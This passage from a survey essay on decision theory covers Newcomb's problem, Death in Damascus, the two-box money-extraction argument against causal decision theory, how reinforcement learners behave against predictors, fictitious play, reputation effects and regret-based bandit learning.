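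That rule gives the verdict Ahmed wanted by valuing a decision in light of having made it, which is close to what EDT does. Lu offers a different defence, arguing that the story needs some explanation of how Death predicts people so well, and that the intuition in favour of paying weakens once you supply one. This seems less promising, since Ahmed only needs a predictor who predicts people well and coin tosses badly.

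### Two boxes for a dollar each

In Death in Damascus, you can't decline to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, add that option and argue that you still lose money to the predictor on average if you follow CDT. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. You both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and you have no way of randomising that she can't foresee.

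Whichever box you buy, it contains $3 with probability 0.25. It is therefore worth $0.75, and you lose $0.25 on average. EDT declines.

CDT uses your probabilities from before you choose. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the seller predicted you would buy box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability 1 − *p*₁ and box 2 with probability 1 − *p*₂. Since *p*₁ and *p*₂ can't both be more than 1/2, at least one of the boxes is full with probability 1/2 or more. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, so buying it seems to bring an expected profit of at least $0.50, and CDT recommends buying a box. But your purchase is evidence about her prediction, so once you have paid, you agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

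The usual defence of two-boxers, that they made the best of whatever was in front of them, doesn't help much here. When the seller is right, someone who buys box 1 has bought an empty box while the other held $3, and she would have done better even by buying nothing.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent then values one of them at $1.05 or more, while that box contains $0.945 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are predictable enough for this. They mention an online program that, by October 2020, had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

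They also turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday, and she evaluates that purchase as an outside observer would, expecting to lose $0.25 on average. So she pays the $0.20, though she could have kept all her money by refusing both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

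CDT also gives different advice at different times in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent would pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, but would two-box afterwards if it had not committed. In that problem, the examination ends the agent's influence over what is in the box, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

### How causalists reply

One reply is to toss a coin to choose between the boxes. If the seller can't foresee the result, you find $3 half the time and make $0.50 on average. This is also the only ratifiable policy. Buying a particular box isn't ratifiable, because if you knew you would buy it, you would prefer the other. Declining isn't ratifiable either, because if you knew you would decline, both boxes would probably be full and you would prefer to buy one.

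Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that standard CDT never ranks tossing the coin strictly above both boxes, and permits it only when the boxes are tied. The seller can also watch for coin-tossing and empty the boxes of anyone who does it. Tossing then causes a loss, so a CDT agent picks a box outright, as before. They add that a theory of choice should cover agents who can't be unpredictable, such as a deterministic computer program whose code the seller has read.

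In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that this "standard" CDT judges options by the beliefs you held before deliberating. In the version he prefers, an option has to be best by your beliefs at the moment of choice. Neither purchase meets that condition, so you should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you make a profit and do better than followers of EDT, who buy nothing. If she can foresee it, there is no stable choice, as in Ahmed's case. Schwarz thinks that declining is intuitively better than buying, and that paying $0.20 on Monday would be reasonable only for someone who expected to do something foolish on Tuesday.

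This answers the charge that CDT recommends buying. But it leaves CDT without a recommendation when you most need one, which is when the seller can predict you well.

A causalist could also choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. The plan of refusing both offers beats the plan of paying $0.20, so she avoids the certain loss. Planning doesn't help with a single offer on Tuesday, where there is no earlier decision. It also makes trivial earlier decisions matter. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If you follow the plan that CDT would have chosen on Thursday, you one-box. Without the peppermint decision, your first decision comes after the scan, and you two-box.

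### What the predictor is free to do

Oesterheld and Conitzer mention another repair, which uses the worst-case rule. The buyer considers several probability distributions over the contents of the boxes rather than one, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is. She judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both purchases look bad by this standard, so she declines. She would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every distribution over the contents.

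IBDT uses the same rule but lets the admissible models depend on your policy, which can reverse the answer in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor wants you to leave with as little as possible. Whether you should take one box or both then depends on how much the rules of the game restrict the predictor.

| How the predictor may fill the opaque box | Worst case if you one-box | Worst case if you two-box |
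|---|---|---|
| In any way whatever | $0 | $1,000 |
| As the rules say with probability 0.002, otherwise in any way | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Always as the rules say, to match your policy | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor can do anything, it leaves the opaque box empty, so a maximin agent two-boxes. If its prediction must match your policy, it has to pay you for one-boxing, so a maximin agent one-boxes. Even if this constraint is not certain to apply, one-boxing has the better worst case as long as the probability that it applies is above 0.001.

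In Death in Damascus, the corresponding restriction makes no difference to the best policy. In the asymmetric version, the best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which averages 6.67 whether Death must draw his city from your policy or is free to choose the worse city for you. The restriction does help some weaker policies, such as tossing a fair coin. In Newcomb's problem, it protects you because it forces a hostile predictor to reward you. Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian program also behaves optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus.

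A modeller also has to say whether the predictor can foresee your coin. If the coin is independent of where Death goes in every admissible model, then going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 guarantees you an average of 6.67. If in some models Death goes wherever the coin sends you, the worst-case average of that policy falls to 3.33, and going to Aleppo for certain has a better worst case.

The same detail determines whether a worst-case agent buys a box for $1. If she knows that at least one box is full and that the seller can't predict her coin toss, she can choose a box by tossing the coin and guarantee an average profit of at least $0.50, so she buys. If the seller might predict the toss, or might have left both boxes empty, she doesn't buy.

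## Playing the same problem many times

Suppose an agent knows nothing about the payoffs and has to learn them by playing the same problem repeatedly. In Newcomb's problem, what the agent ends up doing depends on whether the predictor foresees the act itself or only the probability of each act.

Most of the results concern value-based learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate of each act's reward, called the act's Q-value. After each round, it moves the estimate for the act it took towards the reward it received. If the estimate for one-boxing is 6, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 6.4.

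The learner also needs a rule for turning estimates into choices. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *β* is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly among the acts, and as the temperature falls it takes the act with the highest estimate more often.

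The usual theory assumes a Markov decision process, in which rewards depend only on the current state and the act. Bell and colleagues study Newcomblike decision processes, in which the reward and the next state can also depend directly on the learner's policy. Most of their examples have a single state, so every round presents the same problem. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5.

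### Predicting the act or the odds

Suppose the predictor foresees the learner's act with accuracy *R*, even when the learner chooses at random. One-boxing then pays 10*R* on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10(1 − *R*). At *R* = 0.9 these are 9 and 6, so a learner that tries both acts often enough ends up one-boxing. One-boxing pays more when *R* exceeds 0.75, or 0.5005 with the original prizes, which is the same threshold as for EDT. The rewards in this version don't depend on the policy, and Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent it.

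Now suppose the forecast is an independent draw from the learner's policy. If the learner one-boxes with probability *p*, the box is full with probability *p* whichever act the learner takes. One-boxing therefore pays 10*p* on average and two-boxing pays 10*p* + 5.

| Probability of one-boxing | Perfect forecast of the act: one-boxing / two-boxing | Independent draw: one-boxing / two-boxing | Average for the whole policy, either predictor |
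|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 / 5 | 9 / 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 / 5 | 5 / 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 5.5 |

A policy that one-boxes with probability *p* earns 5 + 5*p* on average against either predictor, so the best policy in both cases is to always one-box. But against the independent draw, two-boxing looks better by 5 at every value of *p*. A learner whose estimates keep up with its changing policy will therefore two-box more and more. The box is then full less often, so the learner's estimates for both actions fall, but they stay 5 apart. It ends up earning 5 a round, when it could have earned 10 by always one-boxing.

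This is why the classical learner that Kosoy described one-boxes, while the learners that Bell and colleagues studied end up two-boxing.

In an intermediate case, the predictor foresees the act with probability *m* and otherwise draws its prediction independently. One-boxing then pays 10*m* − 5 more than two-boxing, so the learner one-boxes if *m* is above 1/2. With the original prizes, *m* only has to be above 0.001.

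The same calculation helps show whether such a learner follows EDT or CDT. The learner estimates the average reward for each act under its current policy and ignores causes, so it follows EDT with knowledge of its own policy. When the forecast is an independent draw, the act gives no further evidence about it once the policy is known, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues think the independent draw is the more realistic model for AI systems, which can at least choose pseudo-randomly. But a starting number, the seed, determines every pseudo-random choice. A predictor that has both the seed and the source code can predict the choice, and against that predictor the learner would one-box.

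### Where a learner can come to rest

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, the limit is ratifiable. They assume that the learner takes the act it estimates to be best with a probability that approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA meet the second condition if rewards vary continuously with the policy, the learner keeps trying every act, and its learning rates are suitable.

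The theorem holds because learning would change any policy that isn't ratifiable. If the policy uses an act that pays less than another, the learner's estimates will eventually reveal the difference, and the learner will drop the worse act. If an act that the policy doesn't use would pay more, the learner will find out when it tries that act. In Newcomb's problem with an independent draw, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational choice must be ratifiable, but these learners can settle only on policies that are.

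By Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, every continuous problem of this kind has at least one ratifiable policy, and some have several. Suppose you and an opponent who draws from your policy each receive 2 if you both choose *a*, 1 if you both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. The ratifiable policies are always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3. A learner could therefore settle on always choosing *b* and earn half of what it would earn by always choosing *a*.

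The gap between a ratifiable policy and the best one can be much larger. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, if the learner takes act 1 with probability *p*, that act pays 1 − 100(*p* − 1/2)² and act 2 pays 1 less. The best policy is *p* = 0.505, which earns about 0.50 on average. But act 1 pays more than act 2 whatever *p* is, so the only ratifiable policy is to always take act 1, which earns −24.

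If the learner stops experimenting, the theorem guarantees less. The acts that the final policy uses must still all pay the same, but an unused act might pay more. Every policy that sticks to a single act meets this weaker condition, including always one-boxing. For example, a learner might try two-boxing a few times early on, find the opaque box empty each time, and one-box from then on because it never learned how much two-boxing would pay when the box is full.

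### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner always picks one city with higher probability than the other, so its policy can't converge if it keeps exploring.

A softmax learner can choose the two cities equally often, and it has a reason to keep doing so, because each city becomes less attractive the more often the learner goes there. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on the asymmetric version, in which the ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They set the temperature in round *n* to *n* raised to the power −*α*, so a larger *α* means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations of 5,000 rounds for each value of *α* in a range, and 510,000 for each value in a finer set between 0.5 and 0.55.

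They counted a run as successful if it ended with an estimate of at least 5.5 for Aleppo. Going to Aleppo yields about 6.67 under the ratifiable policy but only 5 under a policy of always going there. The learners converged reliably if the temperature fell slowly enough. The success rate also had a kink at *α* = 0.5, which reappeared whenever they repeated the experiment, but they did not explain it.

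Fast cooling is risky because it soon makes a softmax learner stop trying any act that looks worse. If its first few trips to Damascus go badly, the learner may go to Aleppo from then on, even though Damascus would now yield a reward of 10.

Slow cooling isn't always enough either. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, which has three acts and whose only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/3. Each act's reward is the probability of the next act in a ring, plus a bonus that applies only when all three probabilities are above 1/4. Near the even mixture, the bonus is about five times the act's own probability, so an act that becomes slightly more likely earns a higher reward and becomes more likely still. This drives the policy away from the even mixture. Further out, the bonus disappears. If the learner then favours act 1, act 3 has the highest reward. Once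 it favours act 3, act 2 has the highest reward, and so on around the ring.

They prove that the policy almost surely never converges in this problem if the learner keeps exploring, uses the same learning rate for every act and reacts ever more sharply to small differences between estimates. Softmax learners meet the last condition if their temperature falls to zero.

Their other example of this behaviour, supported by simulations but not proved, is loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the learner. In five runs, a softmax learner with a very slowly falling temperature failed to settle. In five more, an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 kept switching its favourite move, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues conjecture that even the long-run frequency of each move fails to converge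 for ε-greedy learners.

In this game, a learner is better off not settling on the only ratifiable policy, which is to play each move with probability 1/3. That policy averages (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 per round, the worst average of any policy. The best policy is to play the same move every time, because the opponent then does the same and every round is a draw. A learner can't stay with that policy, because if it always plays rock, paper looks like a sure win. But while it cycles slowly from one favourite move to the next, it draws most rounds and does much better than −3.

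Bell and colleagues also ask how often a learner takes each act in the long run, even if its policy never converges. Suppose the problem has a single state and the learner nearly always takes the act that looks best. If it takes two acts in a positive share of rounds in the long run, always taking one must have the same payoff as always taking the other. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, the payoff is 5 for always going to Aleppo and 0 for always staying in Damascus, so the learner can't take both acts in a positive share of rounds in the long run.

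An ε-greedy learner that mostly goes to Aleppo receives 10 on its rare trips to Damascus, so Damascus becomes its greedy choice. Death then follows it there, and it receives 0. If the learner estimates the value of Damascus by averaging past rewards there, the estimate falls back to 5 after about as many zeros as tens, and the learner returns to Aleppo. With little exploration, it spends nearly every round in Aleppo and averages about 5, less than the best policy would earn.

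The same arithmetic can keep an ε-greedy learner one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, even against an independent draw. Suppose it has been one-boxing for a long time and estimates that one-boxing yields 10. When it occasionally tries two-boxing, it gets 15, so it switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing, so two-boxing yields only 5. After about as many 5s as 15s, the learner's average for two-boxing is back to 10, and it returns to one-boxing. The spells of two-boxing are short, so the learner one-boxes in almost every round. Its policy never converges, so this doesn't contradict the theorem about ratifiable limits. If the learner starts by two-boxing instead, the box is empty when it tries one-boxing, and it never changes.

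So some value-based learners can avoid drifting to two-boxing. An ε-greedy learner's policy is always close to a single act, and most of its experience of one-boxing comes from periods when the predictor expected one-boxing. Its estimates can therefore partly reflect the value of the policy as well as the act. A softmax learner changes its odds of choosing each act more gradually and passes through mixed policies, under which it observes higher rewards from two-boxing.

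### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycles

Game theorists ran into the same difficulties decades earlier. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player tallies the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to that tally. Play can settle only on a Nash equilibrium, much as a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that even in these games, when there are several equilibria, play can approach the set of them without settling on any one.

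In Newcomb's problem, fictitious play leads to two-boxing. Two-boxing is your best response to any tally of past forecasts, and a predictor who keeps a tally of your choices soon expects it. Neither player considers that its current move will affect the other's later moves.

Bell and colleagues' model covers some situations that a game doesn't fit well, because a Newcomblike environment can respond to a policy in any way, while players in a game choose best responses. For example, drivers who share the road with a self-driving car probably don't reason correctly about the small chance of a crash, and they rely on a simplified idea of how the car behaves.

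In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game with three moves for each player in which fictitious play never converges. The game has a single equilibrium, but play that starts near it spirals away and ends up in a cycle of six pairs of moves. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou's *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), this upset a widely held belief that learning justified assuming equilibrium play.

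A cycle is stable if it survives small disturbances. Cycles are stable under a continuous form of fictitious play if and only if they are stable under the replicator dynamic, in which each strategy spreads according to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Shapley's result therefore isn't peculiar to one learning method. There is also an efficient test for whether a cycle is stable.

*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) comes close to settling what happens in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. It studies a large population whose members meet in random pairs and best-respond to the population's past play. It compares two similar games. In one, a win gives 2 or 3 and a loss gives −1, and play converges to the equilibrium. In the other, a win gives 1 and a loss gives −2 or −3, and play cycles. In games like these, the equilibrium's stability depends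 on the average payoff there, and a negative average makes it unstable.

In the loss-averse game it is −3, so fictitious play would cycle. If players weight all past rounds equally, the cycle slows down as experience accumulates, as it does in Bell and colleagues' simulations. This supports their conjecture but doesn't prove it, because a fictitious player knows the payoffs and tracks the opponent's moves, while a value-based learner sees only its own rewards.

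If players give more weight to recent rounds, the cycle keeps a steady speed and the average of their play converges. Benaïm and colleagues show that this average is sometimes close to the equilibrium. An observer who looks only at averages could then conclude that the players have reached equilibrium, even though they are still cycling. Their average payoff while cycling is about 0, which is higher than their payoff at the equilibrium.

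### Building a reputation

A predictor might also learn about you from your past acts. Suppose it expects you to repeat your last act. One-boxing now can't change what is in the current box, but it leads the predictor to fill the box in the next round. It costs you $1,000 now and brings you $1,000,000 in the next round, so it is worthwhile if a dollar in the next round is worth more than a tenth of a cent to you now. A value-based learner can discover this if it treats its last act as part of the current state and cares about future rewards. If it considers only the current round's reward, it will two-box.

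This is a causal reason to one-box, so it counts under CDT. It fails if everyone knows which round is last and that you care only about money. You would then two-box in the last round whatever had happened before, so you would gain nothing by one-boxing in the round before that. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove a general result about reputation for a long-run player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier play. The opponents give some positive probability, however small, to the long-run player always playing the act it would most like to commit to. If the long-run player is patient enough, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium is then nearly the commitment payoff or more.

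In Newcomb's problem, the opponents are predictors who each want to be right, and the commitment act is one-boxing. Suppose they start with a probability of 0.001 that you are a committed one-boxer. The bound follows in three steps:

1. A predictor leaves the box empty only if it thinks you are at most 50% likely to one-box.
2. If you one-box anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that you are a committed one-boxer.
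3. After nine doublings that probability is above 1/2, and every later predictor fills the box.

If you always one-box, you therefore find at most nine empty boxes. In the worst case, they come in the first nine rounds. Your discounted average is then about $913,500 a round if you discount each round by 1% relative to the one before, and about $991,000 if you discount by 0.1%. Since you could choose to one-box every time, no equilibrium can give you less.

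The small doubt about what you are like makes a large difference. Manea, in *Reputation*, contrasts this result with the case where everyone knows your payoffs for certain. Without that doubt, a patient player can end up with any of a wide range of payoffs, and two-boxing forever in front of an empty box is an equilibrium.

Economists use the same model for businesses. In an example from Li and Pei (2021), a firm would always save money by putting in less effort, but consumers buy its high-end product only if they expect high effort. High effort corresponds to one-boxing, and the consumers are the predictors.

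Cripps et al. (2005) note that when both players are long-run players, as they would be if you faced the same far-sighted predictor every time, the guarantee holds only in particular classes of games. It can also fail when the game may end before the long-run player benefits from a reputation, but *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) identifies conditions under which that player still gets the commitment payoff.

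A reputation for one-boxing also doesn't help against a predictor that ignores your record. If the predictor instead reads your source code before each round, one-boxing today changes tomorrow's prediction only if doing so changes the program you will run tomorrow.

### Learning which policy to have

A learner can avoid the drift to two-boxing by estimating the value of whole policies. Suppose it follows one policy for 100 rounds, records the average reward and then tries another. Against the independent draw, a policy that one-boxes with probability *p* averages 5 + 5*p*. The learner finds that always one-boxing earns about 10 and always two-boxing about 5, so it keeps one-boxing.

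Evolution can do this without anyone keeping records. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) match players at random with predictors who can observe each player's type. One type accounts for its own predictability when calculating expected utility and one-boxes, while the other ignores it and two-boxes. Evolution favours the one-boxers. The journal version (Albert and Heiner 2003) includes a causal analysis to show that this result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

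*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent ends up acting as EDT recommends if it follows the "law of effect", the rule of repeating whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems. Bell and colleagues' learners don't contradict this result, because it applies to whatever the agent is choosing. If the agent chooses policies, it repeats the policy that has earned the most, which is one-boxing. If it chooses acts under a policy that the predictor already knows, it repeats the act that has earned the most under that policy, which is two-boxing.

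The drawback of testing policies one by one is that there are so many of them. An agent with 20 possible observations and two acts available after each has over a million deterministic policies. As a possible shortcut, Bell and colleagues mention training a model to predict a policy's value from a description of the policy. The model could then estimate the value of policies the agent had never tried.

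The separate field of performative reinforcement learning deals with environments that change in response to the policy in use, such as users who adapt to a recommender system. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. In a single-state problem without other adjustments to the reward, this condition is the same as ratifiability. The standard method is to find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, let the environment respond and repeat. In Newcomb's problem with an independent draw, this method reaches two-boxing after one step and stays there.

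Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy that earns the most after the environment has responded to it. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies and compares the results. For example, a learner in Newcomb's problem that one-boxes half the time can try one-boxing with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. These earn 7.55 and 7.45 on average, so it should one-box more often. If it compared the two acts instead, it would one-box less often, because at a probability of 0.5 one-boxing pays 5 on average and two-boxing pays 10.

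Small steps like these lead to the best policy in Newcomb's problem because every increase in *p* helps. In other problems, they could lead to a policy that is better than similar ones but far from the best. Chen and Huang prove that their method reaches a nearly optimal policy in reasonable time, provided that the environment responds smoothly, the learner visits every state often enough, and a reward for randomising is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. That reward also changes the best policy slightly. With a weight of 1 in Newcomb's problem, the best policy is to one-box with probability about 0.993.

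*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly and lets the learner draw a policy at random for each episode. A mixture of policies is stable if no fixed policy would have done better on average in the environments that came up. In a single-state problem, a learner can get arbitrarily close to stability, however abruptly the environment reacts. With several states, this can be impossible even for a mixture.

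Stable mixtures help in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors but not in Newcomb's problem. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner can pick "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" with equal probability before each episode, and the opponent responds to the policy picked. Every round is then a tie and the average payoff is 0, whereas any fixed move would have averaged −3 against the same opponents. In Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing would have earned more than the mixture did against the same predictions, by 5 times the average probability of one-boxing, so a mixture is stable only if it never one-boxes.

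All these methods require the predictor to respond to the policy the learner is currently trying. Mandal assumes this explicitly and sets aside environments that react to the mixture as a whole. Suppose the predictor reads the learner's entire program, including the rule for picking which policy to try, but can't foresee which one it will pick. The box is then equally likely to be full whether the learner is trying one-boxing or two-boxing. The two-boxing trials earn 5 more per round, so a learner that compares policies drifts to two-boxing, as does a learner that compares acts.

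## A predictor whose rule is unknown or changes

A learner that compares whole policies still needs the predictor to respond to a given policy the same way over time. But a predictor might change its method without notice or react to the learner's past actions. The learner may then know only some constraints on the forecasts, such as a range for their accuracy.

### How a Bayesian becomes confidently wrong

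Suppose a Bayesian learner plays Newcomb's problem many times with the original prizes. It gives a prior probability of 1/2 to each of two hypotheses: the predictor predicts the learner's act with accuracy 0.9 in every round, or it guesses and is right half the time. Both hypotheses are false. The predictor's accuracy is 0.9 in odd-numbered rounds, and it guesses in even-numbered ones, so it is right 70% of the time overall.

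A correct forecast is 1.8 times as likely under the 0.9 hypothesis as under guessing (0.9/0.5), while a mistake is 5 times as likely under guessing (0.5/0.1). In a typical ten rounds, with seven correct forecasts and three mistakes, the evidence favours guessing by 5³/1.8⁷, or about 2 to 1. Each further ten rounds like these roughly doubles the odds again.

| Rounds | Correct forecasts | Probability that the predictor guesses | Expected accuracy | Choice under EDT |
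|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.671 | 0.632 | One-box |
| 50 | 35 | 0.973 | 0.511 | One-box |
| 100 | 70 | 0.9992 | 0.5003 | Two-box |

After 100 rounds the learner is almost certain that the predictor guesses. The accuracy it expects of the predictor has fallen below the threshold of 0.5005, so it starts to two-box. It then averages $301,000 a round, whereas one-boxing would average $700,000. The learner earned more when it had less data, and further data will only make it more certain that the predictor guesses.

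A better set of hypotheses would help, even if all of them were still false. For example, a Bayesian that spread its prior over every fixed accuracy from 0.5 to 1 would have no true hypothesis, but it would settle near 0.7 and one-box.

Good enough hypotheses are harder to find when the predictor is also learning. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the difficulty using two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class itself. If one player uses such a strategy, the other player's hypotheses don't include it. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is called the grain of truth problem, and it remains open.

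A worst-case learner can assume much less, for example only that the predictor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9 in each round. One-boxing then averages at least $500,000, while two-boxing could average as little as $101,000. The learner therefore one-boxes from the start, regardless of when or why the accuracy changes within that range.

### Three benchmarks for regret

Measuring how well a learner does against such a predictor requires choosing a benchmark. For example, the prizes might be 10 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent one, and the predictor might expect the learner to repeat its last act. After the first round, always one-boxing then earns 10 a round, while always two-boxing earns 5.

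A learner can be compared with the best fixed act in hindsight, given the forecasts the predictor actually made, or with the best policy, given how the predictor would have reacted to it. As before, a learner that always one-boxes does worse than the best act, and one that always two-boxes does worse than the best policy.

Infra-Bayesian work uses the worst-case value of the true hypothesis as its benchmark. A hypothesis here is a partial description of the predictor's behaviour, and its worst-case value is the most that a learner who knew the hypothesis could guarantee. The table gives the regret per round against each benchmark. Negative regret means that the learner beat the benchmark.

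| Benchmark | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed act in hindsight | 5 | 0 |
| Best policy, with the predictor reacting | 0 | 5 |
| Worst-case value, if any forecast is possible | −5 | 0 |
| Worst-case value, if the forecast copies the last act | 0 | 5 |

The last two rows differ because the second hypothesis is more specific. If any forecast is possible, a learner can guarantee only the 5 in the transparent box. If the forecast copies the learner's last act, the learner can guarantee 10 a round after the first round by one-boxing.

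No learner can always come close to the payoff of the best policy when the predictor reacts to what the learner does. For example, one predictor might fill the box forever if the learner's first act is to one-box, and otherwise leave it empty forever. A second predictor does the reverse. A learner that doesn't know which predictor it faces will make the wrong first choice against at least one of them with probability at least 1/2. That mistake lowers its payoff by 10 in every later round, so its expected regret against that predictor is at least 5 a round, however long it plays.

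### Exp3 and the predictor that reacts

Learners can always do well by the hindsight benchmark if there are only a few acts. The standard method, Exp3, keeps a weight for each act and tends to choose acts with higher weights, while still trying the others. After each round, it divides the reward by the probability of the act it took and uses the result to raise that act's weight. For example, if it one-boxes with probability 0.2 and receives 10, it credits one-boxing with 50. It one-boxes in a fifth of the rounds, so the credit averages 10 per round, which equals the reward for one-boxing.

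With *K* acts and *T* rounds, Exp3's regret against the best fixed act is of order √(*KT*), apart from logarithmic factors, so the regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. This holds even if an adversary sets each round's rewards after seeing all the learner's earlier acts.

The hindsight benchmark shows what the learner could have earned only if the adversary's behaviour doesn't depend on what the learner does. Against the predictor that expects the learner to repeat its last act, the box is already full or empty when the learner chooses, so two-boxing always earns 5 more in that round. Exp3 drifts to two-boxing and earns 5 a round. Its regret is low by the hindsight benchmark, although it could have earned 10 a round by one-boxing. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls the goal of low regret by this benchmark "modest", since it compares acts only by what each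 would have earned in the current round.

Exp3 can learn to one-box if it chooses between plans, such as one-boxing for 100 rounds or two-boxing for 100 rounds. The first plan earns at least 990 and the second at most 510, so Exp3 settles on one-boxing. With a million plans to choose from, its regret after *T* rounds would be of order 1,000 × √*T*, so it would need far more than a million rounds before its average regret became small.

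The hindsight benchmark can also become unattainable in practice when actions have lasting effects. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of such problems in which any learner's regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with episode length.

### Regret as a rule for choosing

Some decision theorists use regret to make the choice itself. Under minimax regret, you work out how far each option could fall short of the best available option and choose the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. Suppose you can take $5 or an opaque box that holds either $4 or $100. You would take the $5 under maximin but the box under minimax regret, because the box's maximum regret is $1, compared with $95 for the $5.

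Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, apply minimax expected regret to a set of probability distributions in which each distribution has a weight. You multiply the expected regret under each distribution by its weight, then choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest. The weights help with learning because they can fall for distributions that predict badly. If you instead update each distribution in an unweighted set separately, you may never learn which ones to take seriously.

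A distribution with weight 0.3 carries the same information as a contribution whose probabilities sum to 0.3, so weighted sets closely resemble the supracontributions of infra-Bayesianism. But Halpern and Leung's decision rule minimizes the largest weighted regret, while the infra-Bayesian rule minimizes the largest weighted loss.

Kosoy objects that minimizing regret works badly with learning. The closest learning method is an adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3. As described above, such an algorithm can need impossibly many rounds when acts have lasting effects, and its benchmark makes sense as a goal only if the adversary doesn't react. The objection is good for repeated problems with a predictor that watches you, but weaker for a single choice, where many people would probably agree with minimax regret about the box with $4 or $100.

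Regret also depends on which options you count. Suppose you missed an offer yesterday that would have paid $200 if the box held $4 and nothing if it held $100. If you count that offer, your maximum regret is $195 for taking the $5 and $196 for taking the box, so the choice that minimizes maximum regret changes from the box to the $5. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) says it is unclear whether to count such forgone opportunities, and characterizes when a form of consistency over time holds if you do. Maximin avoids the question because it scores each option without comparing it with others.

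### Robust bandits, round by round

In learning theory, a bandit is a repeated choice among "arms", named after slot machines, in which you see only the outcome of the arm you pull. Kosoy's thesis introduced a version with partial hypotheses, now called a robust bandit. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm. At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis from a class that the learner knows. Each round then has four steps:

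1. The learner picks an arm *x*.
2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to *x*.
3. Chance draws an outcome *y* from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), where *r* is a known function.

The adversary may use the whole history and may pick a different distribution each time. The worst-case value *v*(*x*) of an arm is its lowest expected reward over its credal set, and *V*\* is the highest such value of any arm. After *T* rounds, the learner's regret is

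*R* = *T* × *V*\* − E[total reward]

Kosoy illustrates this with a program that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood make a fixed average number of trips to the beach or the cinema. How they divide the trips depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights. The program can learn the average number of trips, but it has to allow for any division between the two destinations.

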